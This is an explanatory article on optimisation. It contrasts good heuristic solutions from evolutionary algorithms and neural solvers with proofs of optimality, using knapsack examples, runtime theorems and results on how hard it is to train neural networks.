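# Do evolutionary and neural optimisers find optimal solutions, and how is their performance justified without proof?

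## The difference between a good solution and a proof that none is better

Optimisation is the search for the best-scoring option among those that satisfy a set of rules. For example, a delivery firm wants the shortest routes that reach all its customers, and a university wants an exam timetable in which no student has two exams at once. Since the 1960s engineers have used evolutionary algorithms, which imitate variation and selection in nature, to solve such problems, and over the past decade or so researchers have also trained neural networks to solve them. Both often produce very good answers, but neither gives us a reason to believe that no better answer exists. Where we have such a reason, it comes from other methods.

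### A bag and three items

The knapsack problem is to choose items so that their total value is as large as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose a bag holds 10 kilograms and there are three items: A weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 12, B weighs 5 and is worth 9, and C weighs 5 and is worth 8.

The *objective* is the number to maximise, here total value, or to minimise, such as distance in routing. The bag and these three items form one *instance*. Rardin and Uzsoy (2001), in *Experimental Evaluation of Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, use "problem" for the general form and "instance" for a particular numerical case. The distinction matters because a method can do well on one instance and badly on another. A *feasible solution* is any candidate that meets the constraints, here any set of items weighing at most 10, including the empty set. The *optimum* is the best objective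 value of any feasible solution, and a solution that reaches it is *optimal*.

A sensible packer might start with the item that gives the most value per kilogram, which is A, at 2.0 against 1.8 for B and 1.6 for C. That leaves 4 kilograms, so neither B nor C fits, and the bag is worth 12. Adding B or C would bring the weight to 11 kilograms, over the limit of 10. Taking A out would leave the bag empty, and swapping it for B or C would lower the value to 9 or 8. A alone is therefore a *local optimum*, meaning that no change of a stated kind (here adding, dropping or swapping one item) improves it. Yet B and C together weigh exactly 10 kilograms and are worth 17.

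Whether a solution is a local optimum depends on which changes count as small. If the packer may also exchange one item for two, A alone is no longer a local optimum. Widening the search in this way has a drawback, which Neumann and Witt describe in *Bioinspired Computation in Combinatorial Optimization* for solutions written as strings of zeros and ones. A search that changes only one position at a time may get stuck, while a search that picks evenly among all possible changes is close to random guessing, because earlier scores no longer guide it. Going from A to B and C changes the status of all three items, and a search that allows three changes at once can reach every possible packing from A in a single step.

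The value-per-kilogram rule is a *heuristic*, a method that looks for good solutions without proving how good they are. On this instance it falls 5 short of 17. On others it does much worse. Given one item of weight 1 and value 2, and another of weight 10 and value 10, it packs the first and ends with a value of 2 when 10 was available.

An *exact method*, if run to the end, returns an optimal solution and a proof that it is optimal. The crudest one lists everything.

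| Packing | Weight | Value | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | yes |
| A | 6 | 12 | yes |
| B | 5 | 9 | yes |
| C | 5 | 8 | yes |
| A, B | 11 | 21 | no |
| A, C | 11 | 20 | no |
| B, C | 10 | 17 | yes |
| A, B, C | 16 | 29 | no |

Five packings are feasible, and the best of them is worth 17. Because the table lists every packing, this proves that no feasible packing is worth more.

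Each additional item doubles the length of the list, because every earlier packing now appears both with and without the new item. Sixty items give 2^60 packings, about 1.15 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 36 years. A thousand such computers would finish in about two weeks, but they would need 37 years for 70 items and about 40 billion years for 100.

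Some exact methods avoid listing every packing. When all weights are whole numbers, *dynamic programming* considers one more item at a time and works out the best value for every capacity from zero up to the limit. For 60 items and a capacity of 10,000, this takes about 600,000 table entries. The method must still account for every packing, but it rules out whole groups at once instead of checking each one.

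### Why a score is easy to check and optimality is not

Anyone can check with two additions that B and C fit and are worth 17. Proving that nothing beats 17 also means ruling out every packing the checker has not looked at. On the 60-item instance, a heuristic that tried a million different packings would have covered fewer than one in a trillion of them. Repeatedly getting the same answer is also weak evidence that it is optimal, since the value-per-kilogram rule returns 12 on the three-item bag every time it runs.

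In the autumn of 2026, researchers found a better method for matrix multiplication and then a proof that its exponent could not be lowered. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers the standard way takes about n³ multiplications, and researchers have spent decades lowering the exponent. Google DeepMind brought it below 2.37117 in August, and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. Each result was a better procedure, but left open whether a still better one existed. Bill Gasarch, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, recalls in its post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that 2.25 looked tidy enough to be the final answer. A few weeks without improvement would have counted as a sign that it was, and he had not considered that someone might prove it.

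In late November OpenAI proved that every arithmetic circuit for the task, meaning every procedure built from additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. This includes procedures nobody has written yet. A proof of optimality always applies to a stated class of solutions, and this one does not cover Boolean circuits, which work on single bits. The question is still open for those.

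### NP-hardness

Computer scientists formalise the difference between finding a solution and checking one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. A method is called fast, or *polynomial-time*, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast method can answer, and the class NP contains those for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. "Is there a packing worth at least 17?" belongs to NP because a proposed packing, such as B and C, can be checked quickly.

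A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a list of cities. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow puts the number of equivalent problems in the tens of thousands. Either all of them have fast methods or none do. The P versus NP question asks which is true, and it was still open in early December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. Fortnow agrees and expects no proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. Basu and Sabin quote another complexity theorist, Scott Aaronson, who wrote in late November that a proof now seemed "not far".

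To say that 17 is the optimum is to claim that some packing is worth 17 and that none is worth more. Anyone can check the first claim if given such a packing, but nobody knows a kind of evidence for the second that is short and quick to check on every instance.

People often take "NP-hard" to mean more than it does. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* that vehicle routing has no polynomial-time exact solution because it is NP-hard, but this holds only if P ≠ NP. NP-hard problems do not necessarily need exponential time either. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that an NP-hard problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether some true-or-false setting of n variables satisfies a list of three-variable conditions, can be solved in less than exponential time. The result does not speed up the best exact methods for the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly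 2^n steps for n cities, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

NP-hardness describes a problem's instances in general as they grow, so a single instance may still be easy. Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that existing tools often solve, or approximate well, many practical instances of such problems, including the travelling salesman problem. NP-hardness explains why heuristics are so common, but it doesn't justify leaving out a proof that an exact method could have produced overnight. Some applications can't wait that long. Rardin and Uzsoy give the example of dispatching automated vehicles in a factory, where an answer must come within a fraction of a second and people use heuristics even when exact methods exist.

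### Four kinds of optimiser

An *evolutionary algorithm* keeps a population of candidates, varies them at random, scores the results and keeps the better ones. Neumann and Witt reduce its design to choosing how to write down a solution, how to score it and how to make new solutions from old ones. For the three-item bag, a solution can be a string of three bits, with 100 for A alone and 011 for B and C. Mutation flips each bit with a small probability, often 1/n for a string of n bits, and crossover combines pieces of two strings into a new one. Selection favours strings with higher scores, and the cycle repeats until the time or evaluations run out. Mutation can flip all three bits at once, so the algorithm can go straight from 100 to 011, though this may take many attempts. The algorithm never computes a limit on how high a score could go.

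*Gradient descent* is the standard way to train a neural network. The network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. The objective is to minimise a loss function, which measures how wrong the outputs are on training examples. At each step, gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, by subtracting the slope times a small number called the learning rate. For example, if the loss is w² for a single weight w, and w is 3, the slope is 6. A learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 2.4, and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The slope only describes how the loss changes near the current weights. The procedure stops wherever the slope is zero, and the loss there may not be the lowest possible.

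A *neural solver* is a network trained to output solutions to instances of a problem. Ba and colleagues counted 344 such methods for routing up to November 2025 and classify them all as heuristics that use a learned rule instead of a handwritten one. Many build a tour one city at a time, with the network choosing the next city from those left. Others score all the connections between cities in one pass and then assemble a tour from the high-scoring ones, or start with a complete tour and improve it. Some designers train the network to imitate an expert solver's solutions. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the network produces tours, receives higher rewards for shorter ones, and shifts towards the choices that led to higher rewards. On the three-item bag, a well-trained network might score B and C higher than A and so pack 17, but it would output only the packing, without a proof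 that no other packing is better.

"Neural optimiser" can mean either the procedure that trains a network, such as gradient descent or its variant Adam, which produces a set of weights, or a trained network that solves problems by producing, for example, a tour or a packing. A neural solver involves both, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Reinforcement learning, for instance, typically aims at a short average tour over many training instances. Even if the weights reached the best possible average, that would not prove that the network's tour for a particular list of cities was the shortest.

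*Program evolution* applies the evolutionary loop to computer programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts: a task with an *evaluator*, the code that checks and scores a candidate; a population of programs; one or more language models that write the variations; and a procedure that selects which programs feed later rounds. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, established the approach. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), FunSearch keeps its programs in separate groups called islands and puts high scorers into the language model's prompt. Unlike a neural solver, AlphaEvolve is not trained on the target problem, so the language model's weights stay fixed while the programs change.

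For the bag, a first program might sort items by value per kilogram and score 12, and a rewritten one that also tries every pair would score 17. The same loop can search for mathematical objects. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) concerns grids of zeros and ones that hold as many ones as possible without containing certain patterns. A record grid proves that the maximum is at least the number of ones it holds, which is called a lower bound, but it doesn't show whether another grid could hold more.

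### Four claims

A result from any of these optimisers can support one of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | On the three-item bag |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | A check of the constraints | A weighs 6, within the limit of 10 |
| Better than a named rival | Both scores on the same instance | B and C are worth 17; the value-per-kilogram rule gets 12 |
| Within a stated percentage of the optimum | A proven limit on what any solution can reach, or a theorem about the method | No packing can be worth more than all three items together, 29 |
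| Optimal | A proof that covers every feasible solution | The table of all eight packings |

Finding a feasible solution can be an achievement. Rardin and Uzsoy describe a life cycle in which the first workable method for a new problem is a contribution, and researchers only later have to show that a new method outperforms existing ones or teaches something new. Beating a rival doesn't show how close a solution is to the optimum: A alone scores 12 and B alone scores 9, but A alone is still 5 short of the optimum.

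Proving that a solution is within some percentage of the best possible requires a *bound*, a proven limit that no solution can beat. The *proven gap* is the distance from the solution to the best available bound, as a percentage of the solution's value. With the crude bound of 29, the gap for B and C is 12/17, or 71%, entirely because the bound is weak, since B and C are optimal. Sharper bounds combined with a method called branching bring the gap to zero without listing every solution. A percentage can also come from a theorem that limits a method's shortfall on every instance, an approach that Rardin and Uzsoy trace to Ronald Graham's 1969 study of scheduling. They warn that such a theorem describes the worst case and may give little information about ordinary ones.

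## What theorems guarantee for evolutionary algorithms

Few theorems about evolutionary algorithms limit how far the result can fall short of the optimum on every instance, as Graham's does for scheduling. Most concern whether the algorithm reaches the optimum if it runs for ever, or how many candidates it must score on average to get there. Theorists largely settled the first question in the 1980s and 1990s, but the answer is nearly useless when running time is limited. Results on the second question are more informative, though most cover problems much simpler than the ones people bring to these algorithms.

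### Running for ever

In *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (1994), Rudolph studied the textbook genetic algorithm, which picks parents with probability proportional to their scores and replaces the whole population with their offspring. Rudolph counted such an algorithm as convergent if the probability that the population contains an optimal string tends to 1 over the generations. The textbook version does not converge on any problem in which some strings score lower than others.

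The proof treats the run as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Each state is a whole population, so with two three-bit strings there are 2^6 = 64 possible states. Mutation can turn any string into any other, so any population can follow any other within one generation, though sometimes with a tiny probability. Such a chain visits every state with a fixed long-run frequency that is above zero and does not depend on the starting state. Populations without the optimum therefore keep recurring, and the probability that the population contains the optimum levels off below 1.

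In the three-item bag, suppose both members of the population are 011, the best packing, and each bit flips with probability 1/3. A copy survives with probability (2/3)^3 = 8/27, so mutation destroys both copies with probability (19/27)^2, or about 50%. The algorithm will keep finding 011 and losing it forever. Sharper selection does not prevent this, as *Linear analysis of genetic algorithms* extends the negative result to several common ways of rescaling the scores before selection.

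Rudolph made the algorithm converge on every problem of this type by adding a slot that stores the best string so far and takes no part in breeding. Once the optimum enters the slot, nothing can remove it. Each generation has at least some fixed chance, however small, of producing the optimum, so the probability of not having found it shrinks towards zero.

But the proof requires very little of the algorithm. Drawing strings at random and remembering the best also converges. Rudolph says that convergence alone is "not of practical interest", because anyone can enumerate a finite search space, and so find the optimum, in finite time. If a developer advertises guaranteed convergence to the global optimum on this basis, random guessing offers the same guarantee.

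### A cooling schedule nobody can afford

Simulated annealing keeps one candidate instead of a population, and its convergence theorem is more precise. At each step it proposes a small random change. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a change that worsens the objective by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The temperature T falls during the run according to a cooling schedule, so the algorithm accepts worsening changes less often.

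Hajek proved in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) how slowly the temperature T must fall. If T = c/ln(1+t) at step t, the probability that the search is at an optimal solution tends to 1 if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local optimum that is not globally optimal. The depth of a local optimum is the smallest amount by which the candidate must get worse before it can reach a better solution.

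On the bag with one-item changes, the only trap is A alone, worth 12. The easiest way out swaps A for B, worth 9, and then adds C, so the depth is 3. With c = 3, the search accepts that loss at step t with probability 1/(1+t). Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992) explain the theorem in *Simulated Annealing* by noting that the sum of these probabilities, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit, so infinitely many escape attempts will succeed. With c = 2, the probability is (1+t)^(−1.5), the sum is about 1.6, and the search may stay at A forever.

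Because the temperature falls with the logarithm of the number of steps, halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps taken. With c = 3, T reaches 1 after about 20 steps, 0.5 after about 400, and 0.1 after about ten trillion. On an instance with a depth of 100, reaching T = 0.2 would take e^500 steps, a number with 218 digits. Users also don't normally know the depth. In practice, people multiply the temperature by a constant slightly below 1 at every step, which violates Hajek's condition. With a factor of 0.99, the temperature drops from 3 to 0.1 in 339 steps.

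Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that the proven bound on simulated annealing's chance of missing the optimum shrinks like a power of the running time, whereas the bound for a plain random walk shrinks exponentially, so the random walk has the better bound. They add that the constants in these bounds are often larger than the number of candidates, and that the analysis cannot show that annealing beats checking every candidate. They review tests by Johnson and colleagues in which annealing did well on some problems and poorly on others. It beat the best traditional heuristics on graph partitioning by at most about 5% in equal time, but consistently lost to the Lin–Kernighan heuristic on the travelling salesman problem.

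They also found no convincing theoretical reason to lower the temperature instead of holding it constant. According to Neumann and Witt, Wegener gave the first natural example where cooling helps in 2005, with a set of spanning-tree instances that take more than polynomial time at every fixed temperature but only polynomial time with a suitable cooling schedule.

### Counting the evaluations

Runtime analysis counts how many candidates an algorithm scores, on average over its random choices, before it first scores an optimal one. It leaves out any stopping rule, so the count ends when the algorithm finds an optimum, whether or not a user could tell that it had.

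The usual subject is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one child per step:

1. Choose a string of n bits at random.
2. Copy it, flipping each bit with probability 1/n independently of the others.
3. Keep the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. Otherwise keep the original.
4. Go back to step 2.

The standard first exercise is OneMax, where the score is the number of ones in the string. Suppose k zeros remain. A step improves the score if it flips one of them and leaves the other n − 1 bits alone. For a particular zero, this has probability (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. Since there are k zeros, the chance of improvement is at least k/(en), and the average wait is at most en/k steps. Adding up these bounds for k = n, n − 1, …, 1 gives an average total of at most en(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) steps, which is roughly e·n·ln n.

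For n = 100 the sum comes to 1,410 evaluations, out of about 10^30 possible strings. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014) worked out the average almost exactly in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, and their formula gives about 1,070. A quarter of those evaluations, about 270, are spent flipping the last zero without changing any other bit.

Droste, Jansen and Wegener (1998), in *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, proved that the algorithm also optimises every linear function in time of order n ln n. In a linear function, each bit adds its own fixed amount to the score, as items add value to a knapsack with no weight limit. The paper also showed that only mutation rates of order 1/n can ensure this speed.

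A theorem like this can support a claim about an actual run. The average of at most 1,410 evaluations holds from any starting string, so by Markov's inequality, any stretch of 2,820 evaluations fails to find the optimum at most half the time. The chance that ten such stretches in a row all fail is therefore at most 1/1,024. A user who runs the algorithm for 28,200 evaluations has at least a 99.9% chance of finding the optimum, provided that the problem really is OneMax. But nobody needs a search algorithm for OneMax, because its optimum is known to be the string of all ones.

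### When all the bits must flip at once

When the weight limit on the three items is restored, an algorithm that holds A alone accepts only one other packing, B and C together. Reaching it means flipping all three bits at once, which has probability (1/3)^3 = 1/27 at each step, so the wait averages 27 steps, whereas listing all the packings takes eight.

The gap widens quickly with the number of items. Suppose the bag holds at most n − 1 kilograms. One big item weighs n − 1 kilograms and is worth n − 1.5, and n − 1 small items weigh 1 kilogram and are worth 1 each. The best packing is all the small items, which fill the bag and are worth n − 1. If any small item is missing, the rest are worth at most n − 2, less than the big item. A search that holds the big item must therefore flip all n bits at once, which has probability 1/n^n at each step. For 10 items that takes ten billion steps on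 average, while checking every packing takes 1,024. For 20 items it takes about 10^26 steps, compared with about a million packings.

Neumann and Witt explain that any string can turn into an optimal one in a single step with probability at least 1/n^n, so the expected time to find an optimum is at most n^n on any problem. For the 60-item knapsack, this bound is about 5 × 10^106 evaluations, although there are only about 10^18 possible packings.

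In the bag with one big item, many runs avoid the trap because a lucky start leads them to collect the small items. Lucky starts are much rarer with trap functions, which score a string by its number of ones, like OneMax, but give the highest score to the string with none. Climbing leads away from the optimum, and nearly every run ends at the string of all ones. Hwang and colleagues credit Droste, Jansen and Wegener with functions on which the (1+1) algorithm takes time of order n^n.

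A cleverer algorithm would not rescue the user here. If a method learns about the problem only by scoring candidates, then, as Lehre and Witt note in *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*, it needs (2^n + 1)/2 evaluations on average for the hardest trap, about half the search space. (The no-free-lunch theorems make a related point about performance averaged over all possible objectives.)

Droste and colleagues showed that the (1+1) algorithm can need exponential time even on a function with no local optima, where every non-optimal string has a better neighbour one bit flip away. Their function contains an exponentially long path through the space of strings. Each step along the path improves the score, but any shortcut requires many bits to flip together.

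Crossover can reduce the running time. Hwang and colleagues cite a function on which an algorithm with both crossover and mutation takes polynomial time, while the (1+1) algorithm takes exponential time. They also mention a more natural problem, finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points, where crossover reduces the time from order n^4 to order n^3 log n.

### Theorems about algorithms people use

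NSGA-II, one of the most widely used evolutionary algorithms, handles problems with several objectives, such as designing a bridge that is both cheap and light. It looks for the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. For two decades nobody proved a runtime theorem for it. Several now exist, and some are discouraging. Zheng and Doerr proved that NSGA-II needs at least exponential time to find the whole front on a simple bit-counting problem with three or more objectives, even though every bit string in that problem lies on the front.

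*Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* (2025) analyses NSGA-III, the successor to NSGA-II, on the task of maximising both the number of ones and the number of zeros in a string of n bits. The front has n + 1 points, and the algorithm needs on average at least order n² ln(n)/μ generations to find all of them, where μ is the population size and must not be much larger than n. Each generation evaluates μ new candidates, so the total is at least order n² ln n evaluations. For n = 100 that is about 46,000 times an unspecified constant, so the bound can't be used to plan a computing budget.

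In 2023, Cerf, Doerr and colleagues proved the first guarantee for NSGA-II on a standard combinatorial problem, the NP-hard problem of finding spanning trees with two kinds of cost. They showed that the algorithm finds all the extreme points of the Pareto front, which are the trade-offs that are best for some weighting of the two costs. The theorem requires a population of at least 4((n − 1)w + 1), where n is the number of points to connect and w is the largest cost. With 100 points and costs up to 1,000, that is about 396,000 members, while practitioners commonly use about a hundred.

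Some theorems do guarantee a solution within a fixed percentage of the optimum. One concerns the NP-hard problem of dividing a list of jobs between two machines so that all the work finishes as early as possible. Suppose the busier machine has x hours of work, the other has y, and moving any single job off the busier machine would not help. Then every job on the busier machine lasts at least x − y hours. If it has only one job, the schedule is optimal. If it has two or more, x is at least 2(x − y), so y is at least x/2. The total work is then at least 1.5x, and no schedule can finish in less than half of that, 0.75x. So x is at most 4/3 of the optimum. Jobs of 2, 2, 1 and 1 hours can reach this limit, because putting both long jobs on one machine takes 4 hours and the optimum is 3. Witt proved in 2005 that the (1+1) algorithm reaches a schedule within this factor in an expected time of order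 n² on every list of n jobs.

That guarantee applies to the scheduling problem and does not carry over to other problems. In vertex cover, the task is to choose as few points of a network as possible so that every line has a chosen end. Suppose each of 10 hubs is joined to each of 90 outer points. The hubs form the smallest cover, but the 90 outer points are also a cover. The (1+1) algorithm can leave that larger cover only by adding all ten hubs and dropping at least ten outer points in one step, which has a probability of about 3 in 10^28. Most runs would select all the hubs before all the outer points, but some would not. A simple rule does better in the worst case. It picks a line that has no chosen end, takes both its ends, and repeats until every line is covered. The picked lines share no points, so any cover needs at least one point from each, and the rule never uses more than twice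 the minimum.

Evolution strategies, the evolutionary algorithms for continuous variables, sample candidates around a centre and move the centre towards the better ones. Theorists had already proved that several of them, including the leading method, CMA-ES, converge fast on certain classes of functions. Gissler (2026), in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima*, extended such proofs to smooth functions with many minima. If the search starts close enough to a minimum where the function curves upwards in every direction, with a small enough step size, then with high probability the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per iteration. This supports a claim that the run has converged to a local minimum, but gives no reason to think that this minimum is the lowest one.

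Language models have begun to write such proofs. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a model proposes an algorithm and proves an upper limit on its expected time, and the proof checker Lean verifies each formal step. The pipeline does not compare algorithms by experiment. Its proofs use drift analysis, which assigns each state of the algorithm a distance from the goal, here between 0 and 1, and bounds how fast that distance shrinks on average. If each step makes progress of at least ε with probability at least p, and setbacks are rare enough, the expected time is at most 4/(εp). For example, when the score is the number of ones before the first zero in a string of n bits, the (1+1) algorithm gets at least 1/n closer to the goal with probability at least 1/(en) at each step. The upper limit is therefore 4en², or about 109,000 evaluations for n = 100.

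In Lehre's experiments, 12 of 15 runs with the strongest models ended with a verified bound. In nine of those 12, the bound was polynomial without relying on computation that the theory does not count. This distinction matters because the theory counts only evaluations. Lehre and Witt give the example of maximum clique, an NP-hard problem. An algorithm can evaluate every pair of nodes to learn the whole network, then find the answer by brute force without that search being counted.

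On the CycleUncover problem, the model's algorithm takes expected time of order n², while the (1+1) algorithm takes exponential time. This changes how people can design heuristics, since systems such as AlphaEvolve only test what they produce. So far, it applies only to problems that someone has already defined mathematically.

Most of the field still works at a smaller scale. *Improved Runtime Bound for the (μ + 1) EA on BinVal* (2026) concerns an algorithm with several parents on a function whose value is the string read as a binary number. *First Mathematical Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* (2026) extends multi-objective theory from bits to variables with several values, such as the choice of one machine out of five. A factory scheduler has thousands of such variables, many kinds of constraints and an objective that may come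 from a simulation. I know of no runtime theorem that shows how long such a scheduler would need to run.

### Reading a flat curve

Instead, the owner has a plot of the best score so far against the number of evaluations. The line climbs quickly at first, then in rarer steps, and eventually goes flat. Neumann and Witt note that people often stop a run after a fixed number of iterations or after a certain number of steps without progress.

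Stopping a run because it has stopped improving can go wrong even on an easy problem. With one zero left on 100-bit OneMax, the chance of 100 steps without improvement is 69%, so a user who stops after 100 such steps will probably stop one bit short. On the 20-item bag with one big item, the plot can look just as flat at 18.5 while the optimum is 19, but the average wait for the next improvement would be about three trillion years at a million evaluations per second. A computer could list all the packings in about a second.

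A long run without improvement gives some evidence about which improving changes remain. In the (1+1) algorithm, a particular change of k bits out of n comes up with probability (1/n)^k (1 − 1/n)^(n−k) at each step. A user can therefore calculate how likely a 100-bit run would be to go a million steps without improving if exactly one improving change, of k bits, existed.

| Bits the improvement must flip | Expected occurrences in a million steps | Chance of missing it |
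|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,697 | practically zero |
| 2 | 37 | less than 1 in 10^16 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.004 | 99.6% |

After a million steps without improvement, the user can be confident that no change of one or two bits would help, and can claim a local optimum in that sense. The run gives little evidence about three-bit changes and almost none about larger ones. Another million steps would barely alter this, and a hundred million would settle only the three-bit case. A million steps without improvement is stronger evidence against many improving three-bit changes than against a single one, because each would have had its own chance to occur. Other mutation rules need their own calculation.

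For a population, the number of distinct candidates is also worth recording. Crossover between identical strings returns the same string, so once all the members are identical, only mutation can produce anything new. A flat line then means that the population has collapsed onto one solution, which may or may not be good.

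## Whether neural network training reaches the lowest loss

Training a neural network produces a similar plot, in which the loss falls and then levels off. Whether the loss could go lower depends on the network. Some very wide networks reach a loss of zero, the lowest possible value, but small ones can stop well above their optimum. For large language models, nobody knows what the lowest possible loss is.

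### Two examples and one weight

Training searches for the weights that give the lowest total loss over the training examples. Consider a network with one input x, one weight w and the output max(0, wx). This operation, called ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and a unit that applies it is a neuron. Suppose the output should be 1 when x = 1 and 0.5 when x = −1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors.

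If w is positive, the network outputs w at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, so the loss is (w − 1)² + 0.25. Its lowest value is 0.25, at w = 1. If w is negative, the outputs are 0 and −w, and the loss is 1 + (−w − 0.5)². Its lowest value is 1, at w = −0.5. The loss is 1.25 at w = 0, between these two minima.

Gradient descent that starts at w = −0.2 with a learning rate of 0.1 moves to −0.26 and then continues towards −0.5. The slope there is zero, so the search stays there, at a loss four times the lowest possible.

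This could not happen if the loss were *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex function has no valley except the lowest one, so any point where the slope is zero is an optimum. The loss here is not convex, because the line joining the two valley floors passes through 0.75 at w = 0, below the actual loss of 1.25.

The loss of larger networks is non-convex for another reason as well. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their weights, leaves the output unchanged, so a network with ten hidden neurons has up to 3,628,800 equally good copies of every solution. It doesn't matter which copy training reaches, but the loss usually rises between them.

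### How hard exact training is

With one weight, checking both valleys is enough to find the lowest loss. No fast method can find it for every network unless P = NP. Blum and Rivest proved this in 1992 for a network with two hidden nodes and one output node, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. They showed that deciding whether any choice of weights classifies every training example correctly is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. For a single node, linear programming, a fast method for problems with linear constraints, can answer the same question.

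The proof turns set splitting, a known NP-hard puzzle, into training data. The puzzle asks whether items can go into two groups so that no listed set falls entirely in one group. Blum and Rivest represent each item as a point labelled "no" and each listed set as the sum of its items' points, labelled "yes". They also label the origin "yes". In the main case, the network outputs yes only if both hidden nodes do. A hidden node that outputs yes for the origin and no for every item in a set must also output no for the set's own point. Weights that classify every point correctly therefore split the items as the puzzle requires, so finding them is as hard as solving the puzzle.

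*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) cites proofs that training is NP-hard even for a single ReLU neuron. It also proves that deciding whether a given network has weights that bring the total error down to a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. Such problems are called complete for the existential theory of the reals, or ∃ℝ-complete. The class ∃ℝ contains all of NP, and most researchers expect it to be strictly larger.

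Showing that a solution achieves a claimed value is usually the easy half of proving it optimal, but for neural networks even this can be difficult. Anyone can confirm that a packing is worth 17 by adding two numbers. For a network, the natural evidence that a loss is achievable is the list of weights. But *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some training data made entirely of whole numbers, every set of weights that fits exactly includes irrational ones. For such data, no list of finite decimals can show that an exact fit exists.

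In practice, solvers for NP-complete problems often find an optimal solution and prove that it is optimal, but Bertschinger and colleagues know of no general solver for ∃ℝ-complete problems. The available exact algorithms for these problems take at least exponential time in the number of variables. Abrahamsen and colleagues give the example of finding the smallest square that can hold eleven unit squares without overlap. A fairly small formula can express this problem, but when they wrote, mathematicians knew only that the side length is between about 3.79 and 3.88.

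Abrahamsen and colleagues' proof uses a network that lacks some connections and would have been easy to train with all of them. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) credits Zhang with a similar result from 1992 for networks in which some weights are fixed in advance. Bertschinger and colleagues proved their theorem without such restrictions, for ordinary fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, two inputs and two outputs. With only one output, the training problem is in NP.

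The theorems concern the hardest instances and exact optima, so they do not show that a particular training run has failed. Abrahamsen and colleagues do not know whether getting within a small error of the optimum is also hard. They call their theorem an indication of practical difficulty and point out that real networks store weights in 32 bits or as few as 8. Finite precision makes the search finite, but a network with just 1,000 eight-bit weights has 2^8000 possible settings.

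### Why wide networks can reach zero

A second neuron can remove the trap in the two-example problem. If the output is max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x), the weights 1 and −0.5 fit both examples exactly. Gradient descent finds such a fit if the weights start small and with opposite signs, because a positive weight affects only the output at x = 1 and a negative weight affects only the output at x = −1. If both weights start with the same sign, the error on one example never shrinks. With ten neurons and random signs, all the weights start with the same sign in one run in 512.

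Extra neurons also speed up the descent. If five of the ten weights are positive, each step moves all five. With a learning rate of 0.01, the error at x = 1 shrinks by 10% per step, and after 50 steps about 0.5% of it remains.

In 2019, Du, Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for much more general data, using networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Their proof tracks the errors rather than the weights. For n training examples, an n-by-n table determines how the errors change at each step. Each entry measures how far a gradient step on one example moves the prediction for another. In the two-example problem, the diagonal entries are the numbers of positive and negative weights, up to a constant factor, and the other entries are zero.

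The table's smallest eigenvalue, λ, gives the slowest rate at which any pattern of errors shrinks, so training succeeds if λ stays above zero. With enough neurons, random starting weights very probably produce a table close to a fixed one that depends only on the inputs. The fixed table's λ is above zero as long as no two inputs are multiples of each other. Each neuron's weights also need to change less when there are more neurons, so the table hardly changes during training. The errors therefore keep shrinking at a steady rate, and the loss tends to zero.

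The proof needs a width of order n^6/λ^4. For 1,000 examples, n^6 alone is 10^18 neurons, more than any network has ever had. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved a similar theorem for deep networks, also in 2019. In a later comparison, Zou and Gu gave the width that theorem needs as order n^24 L^12, where L is the number of layers.

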